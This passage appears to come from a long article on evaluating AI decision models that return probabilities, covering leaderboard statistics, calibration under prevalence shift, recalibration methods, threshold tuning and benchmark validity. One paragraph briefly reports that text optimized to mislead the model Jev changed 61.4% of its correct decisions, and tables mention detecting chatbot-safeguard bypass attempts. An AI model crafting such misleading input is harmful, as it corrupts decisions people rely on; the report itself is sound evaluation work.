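Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, ran this experiment on real outputs from nine classifiers that detect toxic comments. They made a copy of each classifier that rounded every output to 0 or 1. A good measure should rank the originals above their artificially certain copies. The researchers summarized each ranking by its average precision, which is 1 when all the originals come first.

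| Measure | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve (how well the outputs separate toxic from harmless) | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.38 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.33 to 0.34 |

With nine originals and nine copies, the lowest possible value is 0.334. The Bradley–Terry ranking therefore put almost every copy above every original. F1 gave each copy the same score as its original, because it uses only the final labels. Mean absolute error did almost as badly as Bradley–Terry. This is mathematically expected, because mean absolute error is the linear score reversed, but Levtsov and Ustalov describe most copies as dropping when this measure is used.

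The same distortion appeared without any tampering. One of the nine classifiers, XGBoost, already returned only zeros and ones, and it won a disproportionate number of comparisons. The rank correlation between the Bradley–Terry order and accuracy was −0.23. Rounding every classifier's outputs, so that none could gain from extra certainty, raised the correlation to 0.93.

The experiment probably overstates how well the classifiers did, because the researchers had no correct labels and used the majority vote of the nine classifiers instead. When accuracy is high, certainty is rewarded more often. On film reviews with five possible ratings, a harder task, the Bradley–Terry ranking had an average precision of about 0.70, so most originals stayed above their copies. Levtsov and Ustalov recommend pairwise comparison only for models whose outputs have a similar range. A ranking that mixes decision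 models with text-writing models at a default confidence of 1 would go against that recommendation.

### Leads that could be luck

Drex Max passed 63% of AA-Paperclip's 1,500 documents and GLiDE passed 62%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a result, is

√(0.63 × 0.37 / 1,500) = 0.0125

or 1.25 percentage points. On another 1,500 documents of the same kind, a model with a true pass rate of 63% would usually score between 60.6% and 65.4%. Some of the luck cancels when two models process the same documents. If exactly one of the two passed on 20% of the documents, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 1.2 points, still more than the gap.

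The Decision Score is no better than accuracy at telling apart models that report a calibrated 63% confidence on every document. The score's standard error for such a model is only 0.79 points, but a one-point change in accuracy also moves the score by only 0.63 points, so the two effects cancel.

A one-point lead on the whole index is just as doubtful. AA-Paperclip alone contributes a standard error of about a quarter of a point to each model's index score. AA-Symmetry has only 120 base questions and could contribute a standard error of up to 0.37 points for a model that scores 92 on it, like Snap 1.3. If chance errors were independent between models, these two tests alone would give the difference between two leading models a standard error of up to 0.6 points. Snap 1.3's one-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it is better than d1.3-ultra. The reversal between GLiDE and Drex Max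 may also be partly due to chance, since both round to the same index score.

If models K and L made independent errors, a benchmark would need about 4,900 questions for the 1.5-point difference between them to equal two standard errors.

JEVal is large enough to settle some comparisons but not others. Its standard error for an accuracy of 79% is 0.39 points, so the 0.45-point difference in accuracy between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and SII-Decision-27B could easily be chance. The gap of 0.10 between their Brier scores is at least ten times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The two models are therefore about equally accurate, but one has much better confidence. SII-Decision-27B's lead of 0.008 over Jev on the Brier score could well be chance, and Duan and colleagues describe those two models as performing on par.

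The top score on a leaderboard is also biased upward, because the model that earns it was usually lucky as well as good. Suppose ten models each have a true pass rate of 63% on 1,500 documents and their errors are independent. The highest of the ten scores will be 64.9% on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize. Real models tend to fail on the same documents, which makes the bias smaller.

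In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the bias on 14 benchmarks of text-writing models and agents. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, they repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all 173 models on each draw. They then measured how much higher each draw's winner scored on that draw than on the full set, and scaled the average down to match a benchmark of 500 tasks.

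The two models tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified scored 79.2%, which the correction lowered to 78.3%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, while the third-place model came first in 26.4%. The benchmark couldn't separate the 13 models in the leading group. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the 0.9 points that the researchers attribute to luck.

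Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. The largest correction was for a benchmark with 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models were in the leading group. To check the method, the researchers chose a winner using half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

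None of the 14 benchmarks tested decision models, but the calculation works for any score that is an average over tasks, including the Decision Score. Artificial Analysis could therefore publish leading groups for each of its tests, as Xu and colleagues recommend. Adding questions would also reduce the winner's bias, but halving it takes about four times as many questions.

The correction covers only the luck of which tasks a benchmark includes. Xu and colleagues note that selective reporting can add bias, and scoring confidence creates more opportunities for it. On JEVal, GPT-6 Luna's developer could advertise first place on accuracy, and SII-Decision-27B's developers first place on ECE or the Brier score.

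## Does calibration on a benchmark carry over to a user's own data?

Calibration on a benchmark often doesn't carry over to a user's own data. A decision model returns the same probability for the same text and question regardless of who sends them, but how often such answers are right depends on the sender's data. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) gives the example of two companies that define spam in the same way but receive different mixes of email. Jev would give the same email the same probability at both companies, so it could be calibrated for one and not the other.

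### When the class is rarer

Prevalence is the share of cases that truly belong to a given class. Suppose a benchmark contains 500 phishing emails and 500 legitimate ones. A model classifies 90% of each kind correctly and assigns a confidence of 0.90 to every answer. A company then runs the model on 1,000 emails, 50 of which are phishing.

| | Benchmark, 50% phishing | Company, 5% phishing |
|---|---|---|
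| Phishing emails flagged | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
| Legitimate emails flagged | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 32% |
| Share of "not phishing" answers that are right | 90% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

On the company's emails, two thirds of the flags are false alarms, but the model still gives each one a confidence of 0.90. If checking a flag takes one minute and acting on a false alarm wastes four, the threshold for acting without a check is 0.75, so the program acts on all 140 flags. The 95 false alarms waste 380 minutes, whereas checking every flag would have taken 140.

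A benchmark that scores only the chosen answer can't detect this problem. In both columns the confidence is always 0.90 and 90% of the answers are right, so the ECE is zero and the Decision Score is 90.5. An ECE based on the probability of phishing would be zero on the benchmark but 0.16 at the company.

Researchers call this *prevalence shift* if the proportions of the classes change but the emails within each class stay the same. An exact correction then exists. It uses odds, which are p / (1 − p):

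corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of the new prevalence / odds of the old prevalence)

A probability of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9. The prevalence odds fall from 1 to 1/19, so the corrected odds are 9/19, or a probability of 32%.

A user rarely knows either prevalence. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) studies corrections that need no labelled examples. It takes the model's average prediction over a set of development examples as the old prevalence. One of the methods it compares, expectation maximization, estimates the new prevalence by averaging the model's probabilities on the new cases, correcting those probabilities with the average, and repeating. The estimate for the company's emails starts at 21%, falls to 12% and settles at the true 5%. This works only if the emails within each class are the same as before. If the company's phishing emails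 are harder to spot than the benchmark's, the estimate will be too low.

### Jev's calibration from task to task

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 data sets, 33 of which have multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Jev's average ECE on those 33 was 0.074, but the error differed in size and direction between question types. The table pools all the answers to each type of question.

| Question type | Data sets | ECE | Typical error |
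|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 22 | 0.028 | Slightly overconfident |
| One yes-or-no question per text | 8 | 0.052 | Probability of yes too low (0.465 on average, when 0.518 were yes) |
| Many yes-or-no questions per text | 3 | 0.168 | Probability of yes far too high (0.209 on average, when 0.041 were yes) |

Prevalence partly explains the last row. One of these data sets has questions about 28 emotions for every comment, and Deußer and colleagues explain that Jev answers each question separately, so it can't take into account that usually only one or two emotions apply.

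Among the multiple-choice sets, Jev had both its lowest accuracy and its worst calibration (an ECE of 0.279) on a set of short texts whose emotion labels came from hashtags. Such labels are noisy, so some of this error is probably due to incorrect labels.

Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, tested Jev on part of BANKING77, where each message must be matched to one of 77 customer intents. Jev was right 79.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 88.1%. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but answers between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Deußer and colleagues found almost the same accuracy and ECE on the full test set, so the overconfidence is not specific to Islam's sample. Islam also describes an audit by Rafe and Das in which Jev was underconfident about Texas police reports of car crashes.

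In medicine, even how Jev compared with another model depended on the questions. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI text-writing model that reasoned before answering and then wrote out its probabilities.

| Benchmark | Jev's ECE | GPT-6 Sol's ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (exam questions) | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 0.141 | 0.141 |
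| DiagnosisArena (difficult cases) | 0.105 | 0.084 |

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in political science. Jev had a lower calibration error than GPT-6 Luna on all eight reading tasks with human labels, but whether it beat Qwen3.8-27B depended on the type of task.

Search provides a further test, because human assessors have judged how well many passages answer particular queries. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev's probabilities with 2,786 such judgments from 2021. Only 66% of the passages that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant.

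The wording of the question explains some errors like this. Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026), in *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers*, used judgments from the same series, for 2019 to 2023. When they asked Jev whether a passage was relevant, with a loose definition of relevance, its ECE was 0.224. When they asked whether the passage answered the query, which is the standard the assessors used, its ECE was 0.075. Both results came from requests containing 100 passages each. With one passage per request, the second question gave an ECE of 0.125. Jev ranked the passages in nearly the same order for both questions. A company that means something slightly different by "urgent" or "relevant" than a benchmark does should therefore expect different calibration, even on identical texts.

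### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

The simplest way to recalibrate a model, temperature scaling, has one adjustable number, the temperature T. The documentation of Ludwig, a machine-learning tool, gives the formula as softmax(logits / T). Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and softmax is the conversion. A user who sees only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1:

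new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + … )

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. A temperature of 2 would change Jev's 0.66 for Frustrated and 0.34 for Angry to 0.58 and 0.42. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

Changing the temperature cannot raise a probability of exactly 0. Islam found that Jev gave the correct intent a probability of 0 in 6.2% of the banking messages. Those messages account for about 30% of Jev's errors, and neither recalibration nor falling back to Jev's second choice can recover the correct answers.

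*Platt scaling* has two adjustable numbers, a and b, and works on the logarithm of the odds:

new p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

The slope a spreads the probabilities out or squeezes them together, and b moves them all up or down. For yes-or-no questions, temperature scaling is the case where a = 1/T and b = 0. The prevalence correction is the case where a = 1 and b is the logarithm of the ratio between the two prevalence odds. For the phishing emails, b is ln(1/19) = −2.94.

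The second number in Platt scaling, b, can matter. Model B, the overconfident ticket sorter, stated 0.97 for answers that were right 80% of the time and 0.90 for answers that were right 60% of the time. Platt scaling with a = 0.77 and b = −1.28 changes these confidences to 0.80 and 0.60, which makes Model B identical to Model A. If each ticket had only two possible teams, the best temperature would be about 3.1, which would change the confidences to 0.76 and 0.67 instead.

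To fit either method, people usually choose the numbers that give the lowest average log penalty on the labelled examples. For one group of questions, Khan and Misri fitted a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of −0.45 to Laya's confidences, which turns a stated 0.95 into 0.57. They also tried isotonic regression, which can fit any step function that never decreases. It can correct more complicated errors, but they warn that it has no safeguard against fitting noise in very small groups.

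A single correction can't fix errors that go in opposite directions. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) describes a scheme with a shared temperature and a further adjustment for each question type, and notes that it still fails when a model is overconfident on one data source and underconfident on another with the same question type. Jev would have this problem with yes-or-no questions, since its probabilities of yes were too low when a text had one question and too high when it had many.

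### How many labels does it take?

Very few labels can be enough to recalibrate a model if they come from the same source as the cases it will be used on. Islam fitted a temperature on 50 labelled messages and measured the ECE on others, repeating this with different random splits. The median ECE fell from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400 labels it fell to 0.058, which is almost the same. The temperature is a single number, so 50 examples are enough to estimate it, and adjusting it can't correct the remaining error.

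*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports larger improvements on examples held out from the fitting. Simple scaling cut a small decision model's ECE from 0.189 to 0.037 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and cut a larger version's ECE from 0.108 to 0.013 on triage. Temperature scaling raised one text-writing model's ECE from 0.093 to 0.144 because the model wrote only a few different probabilities. Platt scaling lowered the same model's ECE to 0.007.

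Zhuang and colleagues tested whether a correction carries over to new data. They fitted Platt scaling on 2,257 judged passages from 2019 and applied it unchanged to the 2021 data, for which assessors judged a new collection of passages by the same standard. They also applied it to four collections from other fields, including news and research on COVID-19.

| Jev's score | 2021 passages, raw | 2021 passages, recalibrated | Other fields, raw | Other fields, recalibrated |
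|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.211 | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.206 |
| Brier score | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.197 | 0.214 |
| Log penalty | 1.315 | 0.478 | 1.044 | 0.654 |

The correction removed more than half of the calibration error on the 2021 passages but increased the error in the other fields. The log penalty improved everywhere, probably because the correction moved probabilities away from 0 and 1. Jev had returned exactly 0 or 1 for 1,006 of the 2021 passages and was wrong on 158 of them. (The researchers replaced these values with ones very close to 0 and 1, so Platt scaling could adjust them.)

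A correction can make results much worse if positive cases are more or less common in the user's data than in the data used to fit it, a difference called prevalence shift. Dinzinger and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to several rerankers, models that sort search results, using 1,000 queries with about one relevant passage each. Their test queries had many more relevant passages, so the recalibrated probabilities were far too low. When a program kept only passages above 0.5, the F1 of the reranker Prism-4B fell from 51.0 to 5.7 out of 100.

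Labels should therefore come from the user's own cases, in their natural proportions. Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, points out that companies may already have such labels. A support application, for instance, may record which team resolved each ticket. Levin advises checking that the stored answer is correct and that it answers the same question the model gets.

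Rare classes need more labels than Islam's 50. If 5% of emails are phishing, a random sample of 50 contains an average of 2.5 phishing emails and has an 8% chance of containing none.

### Errors that recalibration can't remove

Recalibration corrects the scale of the probabilities. Platt scaling with a positive slope never changes their order, so it can't improve discrimination. (Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when questions have more than two options, because the result depends on all the probabilities.)

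The medical tests measure the two kinds of error separately. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho measured discrimination with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect discrimination, and 0.5 means none.

On MetaMedQA, Jev had a lower ECE than GPT-6 Sol and a higher AUROC (0.845 against 0.801). Jev gave 52.9% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.9, and 93.4% of those were right. GPT-6 Sol got 94.2% right on its most confident 52.8%, because its higher overall accuracy (82.7% against 74.8%) made up for its weaker discrimination. A hospital that set GPT-6 Sol's threshold using its own labelled cases could therefore accept about as many answers as with Jev, with no more mistakes. GPT-6 Sol's worse calibration would harm only a hospital that treated its stated probabilities as accurate.

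On DiagnosisArena, Jev's problem was that its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly (AUROC 0.645). When its confidence was at least 0.9, it was still wrong in about one case in four. Recalibration could lower those confidences to about 0.76, which would match its accuracy on those cases, but it couldn't show which answers were wrong. If a mistake is more than about four times as bad as having to do a check, a doctor should check even these answers. GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 71.1% of cases and was right in 91.1% of those.

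### Choosing a threshold

A user who only needs to decide when to act can leave the probabilities alone and move the threshold instead. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) shows this with models that interpret images. When the researchers set each threshold so that the program accepted 80% of clean development cases, Platt scaling changed no decisions in any of 88 comparisons. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, it lowered the error rate among accepted answers from 7.9% to 5.4% in one set of tests.

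In their October 2026 test on 100 apartment-leasing logs, Husain and Saha compared the default threshold of 0.50 with thresholds tuned for F1, which balances precision and recall. In this test, precision is the share of flagged logs that contain an error, and recall is the share of logs with errors that the model flags. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall.

Perplexity's Decider, Liquid AI's d1-ultra and OpenAI's model could reach the 80% the researchers required on both measures. Jev, d1 and Clef-flash couldn't at any threshold, because tuning can't make up for weaker discrimination.

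A threshold that looks best on a set of examples partly fits chance features of that set. Husain and Saha therefore recommend five-fold cross-validation, in which the tester splits the examples into five parts, chooses a threshold on four, measures the result on the fifth, and repeats this for each part. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026) reports that, without such a check, thresholds meant to miss 5% of cases missed up to 17% on new data. Even with cross-validation, 100 logs give only a rough estimate. If half of them contained an error, a measured recall of 80% would have a standard error of nearly six percentage points.

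Deußer and colleagues tuned Jev's thresholds on 1,000 examples per data set and tested them on separate ones. The scores are versions of F1:

| Jev's task | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unfair clauses in terms of service | 0.499 | 0.748 |
| Recognizing 28 emotions | 0.243 | 0.353 |
| Detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards | 0.717 | 0.833 |
| Finding legally void clauses in German contracts | 0.204 | 0.204 |

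The tuned thresholds for emotions were mostly high, with a median of 0.86, which compensates for the inflated probabilities of yes. For the German contracts, 0.5 was already the best threshold on the tuning examples. Only 4.9% of the clauses were void, and Jev couldn't separate them well from the valid ones, so a different threshold didn't help.

Tuning the threshold can replace recalibration as long as the labelled examples resemble future cases and the consequences of a mistake stay the same. A program that recalculates its threshold as those consequences change, or combines probabilities from several models, needs calibrated probabilities.

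### Should benchmarks score raw or recalibrated probabilities?

Recalibrating models before scoring them can change their ranking, as it did for Models K and L and for real models in Zhuang and colleagues' study. The table shows the four models, out of seven, with the best raw Brier scores on the passages from 2021. FLAN-UL2 is an older language model, and the other three are decision models.

| Model | Raw Brier score | Recalibrated Brier score |
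|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider (Perplexity) | 0.192 (1st) | 0.144 (1st) |
| Clef-flash | 0.202 (2nd) | 0.172 (4th) |
| Jev | 0.213 (3rd) | 0.147 (2nd) |
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.237 (4th) | 0.171 (3rd) |

The best argument for recalibrating is that a raw score depends heavily on the question's wording. Zhuang and colleagues asked Jev the relevance question in eight ways, and its raw Brier score ranged from 0.196 to 0.322, enough to move it from second place to fifth among the seven models if the others' scores stayed the same. After recalibration, no wording scored worse than 0.156. A benchmark that scores raw probabilities therefore partly measures how well its wording suits each model, and users who word their questions differently may get a different ranking.

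One reason to score the raw probabilities is that many people use them as the service returns them. These users may have no labelled examples for recalibration, or may not know that they need any. TypeSafe also advertises Jev's probabilities as calibrated, and only raw scores can test that claim. Recalibrated scores could overstate how well a model would do on a user's own data, because the tester would fit the correction on questions with the same wording and prevalence as the test. Zhuang and colleagues' results in other fields show how much worse a correction can do without that match. If leaderboards scored only recalibrated probabilities, developers would have less reason to improve the raw ones.

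Leaderboards should publish both raw and recalibrated scores, because buyers who will recalibrate a model need the recalibrated score and other buyers need the raw one. The recalibrated score gives more weight to discrimination, which users can't add themselves. The raw score only weakly predicts how well calibrated a model will be on a user's own data.

A tester could calculate the recalibrated score by fitting Platt scaling on 100 randomly chosen questions from each benchmark, scoring the model on the rest, and averaging the results over many random splits. The leaderboard could also publish the fitted a and b for each benchmark. If a model's values were similar across very different benchmarks, a user without labels could reasonably apply them to their own data. If the values varied as much as Jev's errors do, the user would know to label some cases before relying on the probabilities.

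## How can one tell whether a benchmark represents real workloads?

A benchmark represents a user's workload if the models that do better on the benchmark also do better on the user's cases. A model that is well calibrated on the benchmark is often less well calibrated on the user's cases, because the user's questions and documents differ from the benchmark's. Accuracy rankings can change for the same reason.

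Researchers who study tests call this *validity*, meaning that a test measures what people take it to measure. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Validity* distinguishes between generalizing to more questions of the same kind and generalizing to the ability that the questions stand for. Standard errors cover only the first kind of generalization. If Artificial Analysis expanded AA-Paperclip from 1,500 documents to 150,000, the results would become very precise, but a company would learn nothing more about how well a model sorts support tickets. The chapter also warns that no single statistic can establish validity, so a user has to compare the benchmark with the workload in several respects.

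### Résumés in a benchmark and résumés at work

*How to Build an AI Résumé Screening Tool* (Shah, 2026) describes getting 300 to 400 résumés in a week for one engineering job. Reading each one carefully takes about two minutes, or eleven hours in total. AA-Paperclip includes résumés, so it looks like a good guide to choosing a model to screen them. The table compares the benchmark with the screening task for an employer who has 350 résumés and wants to interview ten people.

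| | Screening 350 résumés | AA-Paperclip |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One decision per résumé | Five decisions and ten facts per document |
| Documents | Résumés for one job | Résumés, receipts, invoices and AI research papers |
| Typical length | A page or two | About 3,900 tokens |
| Class balance | 3% worth interviewing | Not given in the announcement |
| Cost of errors | Missing a good applicant is worse than reading a poor résumé | One wrong answer fails the document |
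| Source of correct answers | The hiring manager | Not given in the announcement |
| Who gains by fooling the model | Every applicant | Probably nobody |

The two have little in common except the type of document. A model that rejected all 350 applicants would be right about 97% of them but useless to the employer. AA-Paperclip's rule that all 15 answers must be right suits this employer less well than it suits an accounts department, where one wrong figure spoils an invoice.

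The document length in the table comes from Artificial Analysis's billing figures. GLiDE v1.2 reads the document again for each of the 15 questions and uses about 63,000 input tokens per task, while Drex Max reads it once and uses about 9,000. If both models count tokens the same way, the document and one question total about 4,200 tokens, and the document and all 15 questions total about 9,000. Each question is therefore about 340 tokens long and the document about 3,900. A support ticket may have fewer than 100 tokens. Length matters because Jev, like all models, is less reliable on long texts, as TypeSafe's *Jev: For the builders AND dreamers* (2026) acknowledges.

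The number of options matters too. Tang and Zheng cite an experiment in which a model trained on questions with at most four options got much worse when it had to choose among eight. Laya's calibration was also much worse with twelve options than with three to five. A company that needs a model to choose among 40 support teams therefore can't learn much from a benchmark of yes-or-no questions.

Difficulty depends on how cases reach the model. In *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, paddo (2026) ran Jev on a queue of 9,081 uncertain product matches from a price-comparison project. Only about a fifth of the matches were good enough to publish, and about half were "flankers", variants of the intended product. The easy matches never entered this queue, so a benchmark of ordinary product pairs would have understated the job's difficulty. The same thing happens whenever a decision model gets only the cases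 that a simpler rule couldn't settle.

Some applicants will also try to fool a model that screens résumés. In a study that Tang and Zheng cite, adding a neutral passage to a text changed 2.2% of Jev's correct decisions. Adding a passage optimized to mislead Jev changed 61.4%, even though the right answer stayed the same. Few applicants will optimize their résumés that thoroughly, but a benchmark must include misleading documents to measure how often they change a model's decisions.

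The source of the correct answers can bias a ranking in favour of some models. According to paddo, TypeSafe's launch tests compared Jev's answers with those of GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, and so measured agreement instead of correctness. If the reference answers are right 95% of the time, a model that is always right scores 95%, while one that copies the reference answers, mistakes included, scores 100%.

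Even measured speed depends on where the test is run. Almeida says that TypeSafe generally ran its published tests from laptops on the US West Coast, where its service is based. Benchmark Heaven sent its requests from a server in Germany. Light in optical fibre takes about 90 milliseconds to make that round trip of about 18,000 kilometres, which is longer than the 70 milliseconds TypeSafe advertises as its fastest response time.

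### What the Decision Index tests

Version 2 of the Decision Index changed the mix of tasks as well as the scoring. Version 2.1 keeps the same weights. Artificial Analysis describes its six tests as follows:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight in v1 | Weight in v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Paperclip | Make decisions about documents and extract facts | none | 30% |
| EvalSafe-O\*NET-AA | Make judgements about workplace documents | none | 15% |
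| When2Call | Decide when to use a software tool | 25% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience-Decision | Answer knowledge questions or decline | 25% | 15% |
| HLE-MultiChoice | Answer hard exam questions or decline | 25% | 15% |
| AA-Symmetry | Give the same answer when the wording changes | none | 15% |
| WildGuardTest | Recognize harmful requests and responses | 25% | none |

(The old weight of WildGuardTest is the remainder after subtracting the weights of the other three tests.) Exam and knowledge questions fell from 50% of the index to 30%, and tests on private data rose from 25% to 45%.

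The new mix of tests is closer to what companies use decision models for. Almeida's list of uses includes classifying, routing, scoring and extracting, and the two document tests now make up 45% of the index. But the list also includes detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, and the index no longer has a safety test. Artificial Analysis removed WildGuardTest because most models did well on it.

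A test that every model does well on can reasonably be removed from a ranking, but it may still represent real workloads. If it resembles a buyer's own work, the buyer has learned that any of the models will do and can choose the cheapest. Ranking designers need questions that some models get wrong, so they tend to replace ordinary work with harder questions. The 30% weight on exams and knowledge is partly a result of this.

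Another reason to keep such questions is that real documents assume knowledge they don't explain. Routing a message about a chargeback requires knowing that a chargeback is a payment dispute, and screening résumés for an accounting job requires knowing which qualifications an accountant needs. Both tests also let a model decline to answer, and a program that defers uncertain cases can use that information. Since Artificial Analysis doesn't know what its readers will use the models for, a broad test is a reasonable precaution.

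The main argument against the questions is that routing, screening and extraction usually depend on information in the text, whereas an exam question makes the model supply the information itself. These can be very different abilities. In Cloudflare's figures, Clef was far better than Jev at sorting bank customers' queries and far worse on hard science questions. An index made from just these two tests would rank the models according to its weights:

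| Weight on science questions | Clef | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.2 | 79.7 |
| 30% | 80.3 | 79.3 |
| 50% | 71.1 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 48.0 | 78.3 |

The lead changes at a weight of 32%. Reducing the weight from 50% to 30%, as Artificial Analysis did, would move Clef from second place to first. On these figures, a bank that wants to sort its mail should choose Clef whatever the weight.

Another problem with HLE-MultiChoice is that decision models' scores on it currently depend mostly on how often they decline to answer. A combined weight of 30% for the two tests is too much for users who route, screen and extract. These users can remove both tests, because Artificial Analysis publishes a score for each. AA-Paperclip's weight then rises to 43%, the O\*NET test and AA-Symmetry have 21% each, and When2Call has 14%.

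However, the lead that text-writing models have on the index can be explained without exam questions. Claude Haiku 5.5 passes 92% of AA-Paperclip's documents, which gives it a Decision Score of about 92. Drex Max passes 63%, so it couldn't score more than 81.5 even with perfect confidence. AA-Paperclip makes up 30% of the index, so this difference accounts for at least 3.2 index points, which is most of Haiku's lead.

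### TypeSafe's O\*NET benchmark

EvalSafe-O\*NET-AA is Artificial Analysis's version of a benchmark by TypeSafe. O\*NET is the US government's catalogue of occupations. According to O\*NET's *Task Statements*, release 29.1 lists 18,796 tasks, each in a sentence. For example, one task of ergonomics engineers is to collect data by watching people work.

To turn a sentence like that into a test question, someone has to find or invent a document, write a question and options, and decide which option is right. The announcement of version 2 doesn't explain how TypeSafe chose the tasks, who decided the correct answers, or what Artificial Analysis changed for its own version. A buyer should ask for all three before treating the result as evidence about office work. If a language model wrote the documents and supplied the answers, for instance, the test would partly measure agreement with that model.

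A vendor can bias a test without cheating if it writes the kind of question its model was built for. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports that, according to Jev's documentation, the model can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic. A TypeSafe employee who knows this would probably avoid asking whether an invoice is overdue, although accounts departments need to know that every day. But TypeSafe has watched customers use a decision model for longer than most companies have, so it may know better than an outsider which questions customers ask.

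Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, which prevents TypeSafe from publishing only its best results, but any bias in the questions would remain. Readers can look for such bias by checking whether Jev ranks much higher on this test than on the other five. If the questions gave Jev five extra points on this test, its index score would rise by 0.75 points, more than the 0.55 points that separated first and second place in late November.

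O\*NET's breadth is attractive, since it covers work that benchmark authors usually ignore. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 AI benchmarks to the catalogue and found that they covered 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks. They covered 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 in its main healthcare group. (Mercor supplies human experts to AI developers, so it benefits if people want more benchmarks.)

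The O\*NET catalogue also has gaps. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* reports on a Stanford working paper from October 2026, in which researchers built task lists for six occupations from workers' accounts. The new lists matched 75% of O\*NET's tasks and included 79 that O\*NET lacked.

Even a complete catalogue of jobs would not show how people use decision models. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's questions are about customer service, but 80% of a company's requests are. Model M is right on 90% of customer-service questions and 80% of the rest, and Model N is right on 84% of both. Model N scores higher on the benchmark, with 84% against 80.2%, but Model M would be right on 88% of the company's requests and Model N on only 84%.

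| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 2% customer service | 80.2% | 84.0% |
| Company, 80% customer service | 88.0% | 84.0% |

A tester could give common tasks more weight, because O\*NET's *Task Ratings* includes data on how often workers do each one. But how often people do a task may be a poor guide to how often software does it. For example, a company may have a decision model check every command that a coding agent tries to run, thousands of times a day, even though the company never employed anyone to do this.

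### What people use decision models for

There is little public data on actual use. Botmonster Tech counted more than 3,000 GitHub repositories, or shared code projects, exploring Jev within five days of its release. A paper by Ling, Xue and Ye, one of the 28 that Tang and Zheng reviewed, analyses such projects. The projects are useful evidence of what programmers want to try, but very weak evidence of how many requests users make. Three thousand projects making ten test requests each would make 30,000 in total, while a single company that classifies its email could make a million in a day without publishing any code.

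Vendors have much better data on real workloads in their request logs. They could publish the mix of question types, the number of options and the length of texts without revealing any customer's documents. Benchmark designers could then weight their tests to match.

Research papers offer another rough indication of use. Tang and Zheng searched for papers posted between 19 and 24 September 2026 and grouped the 28 they found by the model's role:

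| Role | Papers | Example | What a test should measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing one step of a fixed process | 11 | Checking a contract | Whether quality holds while time or cost falls |
| Controlling a system | 4 | Choosing an agent's next action | Success of the whole job |
| Judging or screening | 6 | Detecting scam calls | Performance on cases designed to deceive |
| Measuring | 3 | Turning crash reports into statistics | Systematic errors and calibration for rare classes |
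| Testing for weaknesses | 3 | Renaming the options | Stability of the decision |
| Studying use | 1 | Public GitHub projects | Not applicable |

What a user can learn from a benchmark of single questions depends on the model's role. A controller that is right 95% of the time at each of 20 steps completes only 36% of jobs without a mistake, if its errors are independent. A researcher who uses the model to measure something may tolerate many errors as long as they cancel out. They didn't cancel out in the study of crash reports, where Jev's probabilities implied that 4.8% of the cases were positive, while human readers found 2.7%.

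### What 28 early papers got right and wrong

Tang and Zheng also examined how well the papers supported their claims, and found no evidence that returning probabilities instead of text makes a model more accurate. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 21 couldn't have detected such an effect because they didn't compare their model with the label probabilities of an ordinary language model. In the most closely controlled comparisons, the two methods were about equally accurate.

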